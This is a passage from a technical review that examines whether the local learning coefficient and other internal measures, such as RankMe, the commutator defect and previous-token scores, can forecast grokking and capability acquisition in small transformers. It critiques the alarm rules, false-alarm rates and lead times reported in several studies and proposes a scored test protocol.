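| Generalizing | 343 | 27,097 |
| Generalizing | 35 | 2,765 |

Cullen and colleagues allow for this by defining an effective width, the number of hidden units whose outgoing weights are not all zero. If the general method leaves most units unused, its LLC can be much lower than 80,896. It can use at most 343 units to get below the top of the memorizing range, and at most 35 to get below the bottom. But they also say that a network needs roughly 105 units to represent modular addition, and 105 units give an LLC of 8,295, which is still within the memorizing range.

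The top of the range applies here. The paper's unsimplified formula for the LLC of the memorizing solution is p/2 times the smaller of the width and the number of independent patterns that random hidden units can produce. Squares of sums can combine into any pattern over the 2,809 addition problems, so the width of 1,024 is the smaller number and the LLC is 27,136. The claimed order then holds if the general method uses fewer than about a third of the units. The same fraction applies at other widths below p².

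The experiments do not show whether the networks meet this condition. For a fixed p, the final estimate rose in proportion to the width, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with idle units added, although Panickssery and Vaintrob had found a much weaker dependence on size in their networks. Cullen and colleagues also confirmed that the final estimate grows linearly with p, as their formula predicts. However, the top of the memorizing range is also proportional to both p and K, so neither the width result nor the p result shows which formula describes the trained networks. Counting the active units before and after grokking would be a direct check, but it would require choosing a cutoff, because training makes many weights small without making them exactly zero.

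Freezing the first layer causes a more basic problem because it makes the memorizing figure similar to a refined LLC for the second layer, while the generalizing figure counts both layers. Part of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from which layers each formula counts.

The frozen description doesn't fit this network exactly either. The proof assumes that the memorizing solution gives the right answer on the whole dataset, but a network that has only memorized its training examples does not. With 1,024 random hidden units, adjusting the second layer alone will almost never fit all 2,809 sums exactly.

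The generalizing formula also overcounts at full width. The loss depends on the network only through 53 scores for each of 2,809 sums, or 148,877 numbers. Counting one half for each constrained direction therefore gives at most about 74,400, which is less than the formula's 80,896. The estimator uses only the 40 percent of sums in the training set, which lowers the limit to about 29,800. If the first layer were free to move, a memorizing network might reach that limit too.

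In their appendices, Cullen and colleagues are cautious about the absolute values of the estimates, which depend heavily on the sampler settings, so they keep the settings constant and look at how the estimates scale. This is sensible, but the experiments therefore can't confirm the predicted difference between the two solutions.

Networks that generalize don't always have lower LLC estimates than networks that memorize. In a separate test on fitting sine waves, Lakkapragada found a lower estimate for a wide network that memorized than for a simpler one that generalized. The two had different architectures, so this isn't a case of grokking, but it shows that a low estimate doesn't always mean that a network has found the rule.

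### What the curves show

The measured curves are more convincing than the formulas. In the main experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained a network of width 1,024 on the 53-hour clock. The LLC estimate peaked before the transition to generalization, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. They got similar curves when they varied the clock size, width, learning rate and weight decay.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) found the same rise and fall with a different measure, based on how far a network can be compressed. This makes it less likely that the shape comes only from the LLC sampler.

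Sampling is also easier here than on most checkpoints because, after memorization, the network is close to a minimum of the training loss. The slope errors Cai described should therefore be small. At the settings Cullen and colleagues give for their experiments (t = 30 and γ = 5), a slope of 0.01 in one direction would lower the estimate by only 0.018.

This supports the claim that the estimate detects internal change. The estimate falls after the network has fit its training data, so training accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the change. The sampler also doesn't use the validation sums.

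But Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of curvature. It rises and falls much as the LLC estimate does until generalization is complete, and the two curves separate only afterward. The LLC estimate therefore adds little to the Hessian trace during the period when a warning would be useful.

The sampler settings may be part of the reason. At these settings, the quadratic formula for the estimate implies that a direction needs a curvature of about 0.17 to contribute half of its full value. If nearly all the curvatures are well below that, the estimate is about three times the trace. Directions with higher curvature count for less in the estimate than in the trace, so the two can diverge when a few directions hold much of the curvature. It would take a measurement of the individual curvatures to tell whether that happened here.

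Higher learning rates led to a shorter delay and a lower peak. Cullen and colleagues measured the delay as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the whole run, and counted only runs that ended with at least 95 percent validation accuracy. A network that fit the training data at once but got almost no validation answers right for the first 40 percent of training would score about 0.4. Cullen and colleagues suggest that high learning rates steer the network away from solutions with a high LLC, but say that this is an interpretation and not a derived result. The learning rate could also affect the delay and the peak separately.

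### Recognizing a peak

Cullen and colleagues report that the LLC estimate tracks generalization, but they didn't test whether it could be used to forecast generalization. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) cites their work for the finding that the LLC "tracks but does not predict" transitions. Their experiments can't show that forecasting fails, and the early peak might still be a useful warning.

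Nobody can recognize a peak when it happens, because the latest estimate is then just the highest so far, as it was at many earlier checkpoints during the rise. Identifying the peak takes a later, lower estimate, or several if the estimates are noisy.

Suppose researchers save a checkpoint every 100 epochs. After the peak, the estimate falls by 1 percent of the peak's height per checkpoint, and noise moves single estimates by about 3 percent. An alarm that responds to any decrease would probably go off several times during the rise. An alarm that waits for a 10 percent drop would go off about 1,000 epochs after the peak. If validation accuracy starts to climb 800 epochs after the peak, that alarm would go off about 200 epochs too late, even though the peak came before the climb.

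An alarm could respond to the start of a change instead of a peak. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tested this on a language task, using a measure other than the LLC. In all 11 runs where the method detected the start of a rise and the network then grokked, the rise began before accuracy jumped. For the LLC, though, the rise accompanies memorization, which also happens in networks that never generalize.

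*Less is More* (2025) found a related pattern in the dimension of a network's internal representations, measured on the training data of a modular addition task. The dimension rose and then dropped in the runs that grokked. In two runs with too little training data to generalize in the available time, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. If the LLC behaves similarly, a rise alone would not show whether a run will generalize, so an alarm would have to trigger on the later fall.

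Even a fall in an internal measure can be a false alarm for delayed generalization. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracked spectral entropy instead of the local learning coefficient, and found that it collapsed both in a transformer that grokked and in a simpler network that never did.

An alarm rule for the LLC would have to specify the sampler settings, how far the estimate must fall, and how many checkpoints it must stay down for. The required fall should be relative to the highest estimate so far, because the peak changes with the learning rate. Researchers would also need a fixed criterion for generalization, such as the first checkpoint above 99 percent validation accuracy.

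Lead time is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both for a different indicator and finds, as expected, that a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. It calculates lead time only from correct alarms, so missed transitions don't reduce the average. A rule that caught only the slowest transitions could therefore have a long average lead time.

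The rule would also have to do better than the validation loss, which can begin to improve before accuracy does. If the LLC estimate follows the validation loss as closely as both studies that tracked it during training report, it may not change any earlier than the validation loss does. The LLC's main advantage would then be that it needs no validation examples, which are easy to collect for modular addition but may not exist for a capability that nobody has thought to test.

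*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which scores forecasts on grokking runs, describes the existing use of the LLC to find stages as retrospective. Researchers could go further with modest compute by extending Lakkapragada's experiment, in which training all 500 networks took about a week on ordinary processors. Of these networks, 332 did not grok. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC only for the 168 that did, and only before and after the transition. Estimates at every checkpoint in both groups would show how often the LLC falls when no generalization follows.

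## Comparisons with other indicators, and forecasts that are scored

An internal signal that always comes before a capability can still be useless as a warning. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 small transformers on modular multiplication and similar tasks, and 179 of them grokked. All 179 memorized their training data first, and memorization preceded grokking by more, on average, than any internal signal Sivasankar tested. But within each task, every run had memorized its data by the same checkpoint, so memorization could not distinguish runs that would generalize early from those that would do so late. The internal signal was little better, since its timing had a rank correlation of 0.18 with that of generalization. Sivasankar has withdrawn an earlier version's claims that the signal causes and predicts grokking.

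### What a forecast has to specify

Researchers have to define an event before they can score a forecast of it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe, requires an absolute criterion, such as a fixed score that the model reaches at two evaluations in a row. Howe first used half of each run's own maximum as the criterion, but this failed twice, once because a single outlier late in training moved the maximum.

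The choice of criterion for grokking can change the lead time severalfold. In one run from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the alarm came at step 200. Test accuracy first reached 95 percent at step 600, which gives a lead time of 400 steps. It did not stay above 98 percent for three evaluations in a row until step 2,900, which gives a lead time of 2,700 steps.

The alarm rule can use only the checkpoints available at the time, and researchers must fix its threshold before they see the test runs. An alarm that comes after the event provides no lead time. If a model acquires the capability without any alarm, that run counts as a miss.

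Researchers also need runs in which the capability never appears. Some of these runs would have produced it with more training, so an alarm in one of them may be early rather than false. It is better to include runs in which the capability cannot form, for example because the training data never reward it. If 10 such runs produce no false alarms, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 runs without a false alarm.

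*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* shows how a good overall score can hide a poor alarm. Its indicator tracks the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and rises when a simple linear model can no longer reproduce how they change. On 17 test runs, the indicator's overall score was 0.93, meaning that a run that grokked would outrank one that didn't in about 93 percent of pairs. The alarms themselves did much worse:

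| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The researchers had chosen the middle rule beforehand, and 6 of its 10 alarms were false. On another set of random seeds, it gave almost no alarms and detected none of the runs that grokked.

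Howe also measures how well the alarm times rank the runs by when the event happens, but always reports this together with the lead time, because an alarm that goes off just as the capability appears would rank the runs perfectly without giving any advance warning. The last requirement is a blind test, in which researchers freeze every constant, train new models and score the forecasts once.

### Measures built from a known mechanism

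The LLC is a general-purpose measure. The alternative is to work out a mechanism first and then measure how much of it has formed. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed why such progress measures might exist. They trained networks on sparse parity, where the input is a string of, say, 50 bits and the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of three particular bits are set. A guess based on only two of those bits is no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't reflect partial progress. The error typically stays near 50 percent for a long time and then drops abruptly.

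The network makes progress throughout training, even though this isn't visible in the loss or the error. A random search that eventually succeeded by chance could produce the same curve, but random searches succeed most often right at the start, and Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million trials. They also showed mathematically that the gradient contains slightly more signal from the relevant bits, which training steadily amplifies.

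*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* applied the idea to a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The researchers first worked out the network's general method, which represents numbers as angles at five key frequencies, and then defined two measures based on it. The restricted loss is calculated with only those five frequencies kept, so it measures how well the general method performs alone. Removing the same frequencies gives the excluded loss, which measures how well the network performs without that method.

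Both measures changed smoothly before the network grokked. The sudden jump in test accuracy came after the general method had formed, while weight decay was removing the memorized answers. This is strong evidence that gradual internal change can precede a sudden change in behavior. But the researchers read the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could calculate these measures only after training.

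Sivasankar's experiments show another difficulty, which is that a mechanism may be detectable only with the right analysis. For modular multiplication, Sivasankar analyzed the same activations with the possible answers listed in an order that matches the structure of multiplication, in numerical order, and in random orders. The signal reached its threshold first with the matching order in all 60 networks. With numerical order and multiplication modulo 97, it never stayed above the threshold for 500 steps in 9 of 20 networks, although all 20 learned the task. In theory the LLC doesn't depend on such choices, which is one reason to hope that it could detect mechanisms nobody has described.

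### Five measures on eight tasks

Billa compared LLC estimates with four other internal measures in six transformers, which had 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model was trained on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as acquired once the model's accuracy on it was at least 50 percent for three checkpoints in a row.

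This criterion is too low for two of the tasks. Parity has only two possible answers, so guessing gets 50 percent. In the task of comparing two large numbers, always answering "less" is right almost half the time. Billa's main comparison is less affected because it uses only the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication).

Billa favors RankMe, a measure that estimates how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. Billa recorded the final layer's activations on 200 examples of a task and found the strength of each independent direction in them (the singular values). These strengths are scaled to add up to 1, and RankMe is the exponential of their entropy. If ten directions are equally strong, RankMe is 10. If there are two directions, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4.

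The table shows the results for the smallest model, which acquired eight of the nine combinations of hard task and difficulty level.

| Measure | What it measures | Changed before acquisition | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions used by the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 second |
| Largest Hessian curvature | Curvature in the most curved direction | 8 of 8, but noisy | 1 second |
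| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients between batches | 8 of 8, but noisy | 6 seconds |
| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients between examples | 3 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| LLC estimate | Rise in loss around the checkpoint | No discrete event | 11 seconds |

RankMe scored 8 of 8, but so would an alarm that went off at step 1,000 regardless of what the model was doing. RankMe collapsed to its minimum between about steps 200 and 1,000 for every task in every model, and the earliest of the eight acquisitions came at step 1,600.

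The experiment also could reveal almost no false alarms, because the models learned the task in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty level and model. One exception was a run that Billa stopped early, and the other was the hardest level of multiplication in the smallest model. RankMe collapsed for all eight tasks at every model size, so it presumably collapsed in the multiplication case too, which would be a false alarm.

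RankMe also did not show which task a model would acquire next. Early in training, it separated hard tasks from easy ones 93 percent of the time, but it was no better than chance at predicting the order in which the model would acquire tasks of similar difficulty.

The result also depends on how the event is defined. Billa also tried defining it as the point where the log-probability of the correct answer had made half of its eventual improvement. RankMe still came first in every hard case in the smallest model, but in only 22 percent of cases in the 85-million-parameter model. Billa objects that accuracy at that point is typically no more than 15 percent, so the model can't yet do the task, which is a good reason not to call it acquisition. Still, in larger models the log-probability often improved before RankMe reached its minimum, although finding the halfway point requires knowing the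 final value.

Billa's result for the LLC estimate is hard to interpret because the text and a figure caption disagree. The text describes an early peak at about step 400, followed by a continuous decline. The caption of the modular arithmetic figure describes the estimate as rising with accuracy, which rose thousands of steps later. If the text is right, the peak came before all eight acquisitions, and the LLC estimate should also have scored 8 of 8 by the rule Billa used for RankMe. The result therefore supports ranking RankMe above the LLC estimate only if the caption is right.

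The sampler settings are another limitation. Billa estimated the LLC only in the smallest model and with a single localization strength of 10,000, which typically keeps each parameter within about 0.01 of its starting value. If the stated inverse temperature of 1 is the full multiplier t in the quadratic formula, a direction would need a curvature of 10,000 to contribute half its maximum to the estimate. The largest curvature Billa reports for modular arithmetic in the first 2,000 steps is 1,600. The estimate would then be close to half the sum of the curvatures divided by 10,000, and would add little information to ordinary curvature.

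It is also unclear which loss the sampler used. Billa lists the estimate as specific to each task in the table, but in the discussion attributes its poor performance to combining tasks at different phases of development. So the experiment is weak evidence against the LLC. It shows that one strongly localized estimate in one small model gave no warning that Billa could recognize.

### One hard task in a larger model

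Billa then looked for the same pattern in Pythia. Seven standard benchmarks showed no gap between RankMe and behavior, which Billa had expected because these tasks are easy for the larger models. Billa screened seven more benchmarks and found a logical deduction task that Pythia-2.8B learns late. The model's accuracy was zero through step 10,000, 24 percent at step 50,000 and 50 percent at step 143,000.

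RankMe on the deduction prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa puts the recovery about 49,000 steps before the capability. The gap would be about 142,000 steps under the 50 percent criterion used for the small models.

RankMe followed almost the same course in Pythia-410M, where it fell to 6.8, compared with 7.8 in the larger model. But the smaller model never learned the task. Its accuracy peaked at 28 percent and then fell to 4 percent. A monitor that took the collapse and recovery as a sign that the model would learn the task would have raised a false alarm for Pythia-410M, though it would have been right about the larger model. Even in the larger model, an alarm in the first 1 percent of training gives almost no information about when the capability will arrive.

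### Curvature growth before grokking

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tests a different measure, the commutator defect. Calculating it involves taking a training step on one batch and then on another, returning to the starting point, and taking the two steps in the opposite order. Both orders lead to the same place if the gradients are the same everywhere nearby, but usually not where the loss landscape curves. The defect is the distance between the two endpoints divided by the product of the two step lengths. Each measurement takes only four gradient computations.

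Dividing by the product of the step lengths makes the defect harder to interpret. If both gradients halved while the curvature and step size stayed the same, then for small steps the distance between the endpoints would also halve, but the product of the step lengths would fall to a quarter, so the defect would double. Some of the rise in the defect may therefore come from gradients shrinking as the network fits its training data.

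An alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of its first three values. Some networks were trained on SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating simple commands, such as "jump twice", into sequences of actions. Others were trained to track how deeply brackets were nested. On SCAN, the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before the network generalized, but one network generalized without any alarm.

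The longest of those leads came from an alarm at step 3,000 in a run that generalized at step 115,000. Such a lead is hard to use because the alarm step gives little information about when the run will generalize. The table shows three groups of runs, each with one learning rate and three random seeds.

| Task and learning rate | Alarm step | Step at which the network generalized |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
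| Commands, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Commands, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Brackets, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Brackets, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Brackets, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |

In the last group, the run with the earliest alarm was the last to generalize. The paper fits a power law relating lead time to generalization time, with an R² of 0.99 for the command task. But lead time is generalization time minus the alarm step. When the alarm always comes early, lead time nearly equals generalization time, so a close fit is almost guaranteed.

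The paper reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, none of which generalized. However, it counted the controls that grokked, not those that set off the alarm. The companion paper on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), has a more informative comparison. In all 12 runs that grokked at the standard learning rate, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps beforehand. But the defect also grew to 30 to 50 times its baseline on two operations where the networks never generalized.

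In the runs that grokked, the defect eventually reached at least 513 times its baseline, so a higher threshold could separate the two groups. Xu notes that the groups overlap early in training and separate clearly only in hindsight. Reporting how much lead time remains at a threshold of, say, 100 times the baseline would be useful.

Interventions suggest that the process behind the defect matters for grokking. Adding noise that raised the defect made networks generalize about a third sooner on the command task and 40 percent sooner on the bracket task, but it had no effect on modular arithmetic. Restricting the directions in which the network could move delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. However, a process that is necessary for generalization can still be a poor predictor of when generalization will happen.

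*ILDR* describes an indicator that ranks runs better. It divides the average distance between groups of activations with different correct answers by the spread within each group. The indicator raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold chosen on a separate run. Over eight runs of modular multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before the network grokked. The rank correlation between the two times, calculated from the paper's figures for each run, is about 0.89. All eight networks grokked, so these runs can't provide a false alarm rate. The method also needs examples with known answers that the network hasn't trained on, and a researcher who has those could track the network's loss on them instead.

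### Forecasting induction in individual runs

Howe's experiments come closest to a proper test. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which parts of a text sometimes repeat. The models differed only in their random seeds. Howe counted a model as having acquired induction once its loss on repeated tokens was lower by at least 2 at two evaluations in a row. A loss lower by 2 means the model gives the correct token roughly seven times the probability.

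The first half of the induction circuit is a head that attends to the previous token, and the alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for this behavior reached 0.10. The alarm times almost perfectly ranked the runs by when they would acquire induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps, about 15 percent of training. A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe had chosen its threshold in hindsight.

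Howe calibrated a 300-step forecast window on half of the runs, and the event fell within the window in all 15 of the others. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a fixed guess would have been fairly close, but the alarm narrowed that range considerably. There were no false alarms in 10 runs on data without repetition, or in 5 runs of one-layer models, which can't form the circuit.

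Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new runs. The forecast window contained the event in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 of 10 runs on a new language. The rule produced no false alarms in the three blocked runs in each test.

The gap did not stay at 975 steps when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a median of 84 percent of the time to acquisition. Howe used this to make a new rule, which predicts acquisition between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. The rule held in all 5 new runs at another learning rate, but it is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a window of about 1,400 steps, almost as wide as the whole range in the first experiment.

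### False alarms from a useful head

In the first language, a previous-token head was of little use to models except as part of the induction circuit. To try to make the rule fail, Howe built another language in which attending to the previous token helps even if nothing repeats. In 10 runs where induction could not form, the rule gave a false alarm every time, as Howe had predicted.

The repaired rule requires two signals at the same evaluation, the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying repeated text. Howe specified this combination before running the test. The rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs of the trap language that did acquire induction, it correctly ranked when each run would acquire it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. This shows that knowledge of a mechanism can produce a good forecast, but to use the second signal, a forecaster must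 also know which behavior to test.

A probe that required no labeled examples did worse. In earlier work on grokking, Howe found a measure based on the spectrum of a network's activity that seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps. It then failed a confirmation test Howe had specified in advance, giving false alarms on new runs that could not generalize. Howe examined individual runs and found that the probe responded largely to the experimental changes in training, whether or not generalization was approaching.

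### What these results imply for the LLC

Howe's experiments show that an internal signal can come much earlier than a change in the training loss and still predict the timing in individual runs. Proponents of the LLC hope for this kind of result, but Howe didn't test the LLC, so the experiments don't show how well it would forecast. The signal also came from a mechanism that researchers had understood since 2022. For induction, an LLC estimate would have to compete with an attention score that takes far less computation.

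The LLC would be most valuable for capabilities with no known precursor, and the failed spectral probe was meant for the same situation. The probe measured something other than the LLC, so its failure isn't evidence against the LLC. But it is a reason to distrust a long lead time until someone has reproduced that lead time on new runs, including blocked ones.

A previous-token head changes a model's internal structure whether or not induction follows, so the LLC estimate could change in either case. As Ji and colleagues note, the estimate alone can't identify which computation changed, so an alarm based on the LLC may also need a second signal. If that signal has to be a test of the expected behavior, the LLC loses some of its advantage for detecting unforeseen capabilities.

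### Putting the LLC estimate through the same test

Howe has released the training and scoring code, so researchers could add the LLC to the same experiment. They would estimate the LLC for the whole model and a refined LLC for each attention head, then compare these with the training loss, the loss on repeated text, the Fisher trace and the previous-token score. They should also include an alarm based only on the step number, since it would have matched RankMe's perfect score in Billa's smallest model.

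The test could run as follows:

1. Train a few pilot models on separate random seeds, including some that can't acquire induction. Use them to choose the sampler settings, and check that sampling doesn't greatly change the models' predictions.
2. Write down an alarm rule for each indicator, using only past checkpoints. For the LLC, this could be a fall of a set percentage below the highest estimate so far that lasts for two checkpoints.
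3. Train 30 new models that can acquire induction and at least 60 that can't. The second group should include one-layer models, models trained without repetition, and models trained on the trap language.
4. Score every indicator on the same runs by its misses, false alarms, lead times and ranking of the runs, counting the lead time of a miss as zero.
5. Freeze all the rules and settings, then repeat the test with a different model width, learning rate and language.

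The second step may be difficult. Hoogland and colleagues found only a very small dip before induction heads appeared, and a rule sensitive enough to detect it could give many false alarms. The pilot runs would show whether averaging over more chains solves this.

Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 sampling steps per LLC estimate. At that rate, estimating the LLC every 100 steps over 7,000 steps of training would take 280,000 sampling steps per run, about 40 times as many steps as the training itself. This is feasible for models this small, and Howe ran all the original experiments on a single consumer graphics card. Separate estimates for every head would multiply the number of sampling steps, so researchers might make them only for some runs.

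An LLC alarm that outperforms the training loss would be a success, but it wouldn't show that the LLC adds anything to the other indicators. To test that, researchers could fit a forecast of the acquisition time using all the other measurements, then add the LLC estimate and see whether the error on new runs falls. If the Fisher trace improves the forecast just as much, the sampler isn't worth the extra compute. If only the LLC estimate improves it, that would be the first good evidence that the LLC contains information about future behavior that simpler measures don't.

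Researchers should also repeat the scoring with the localization strength ten times higher and ten times lower, without changing the alarm rule. Howe's fixed gap failed when the learning rate changed, and an LLC rule could fail in the same way if its sampler settings changed. This test matters even more for a large model, because its developer may train it only once and so have no earlier runs for tuning the sampler, and no versions without the capability in which to check for false alarms.
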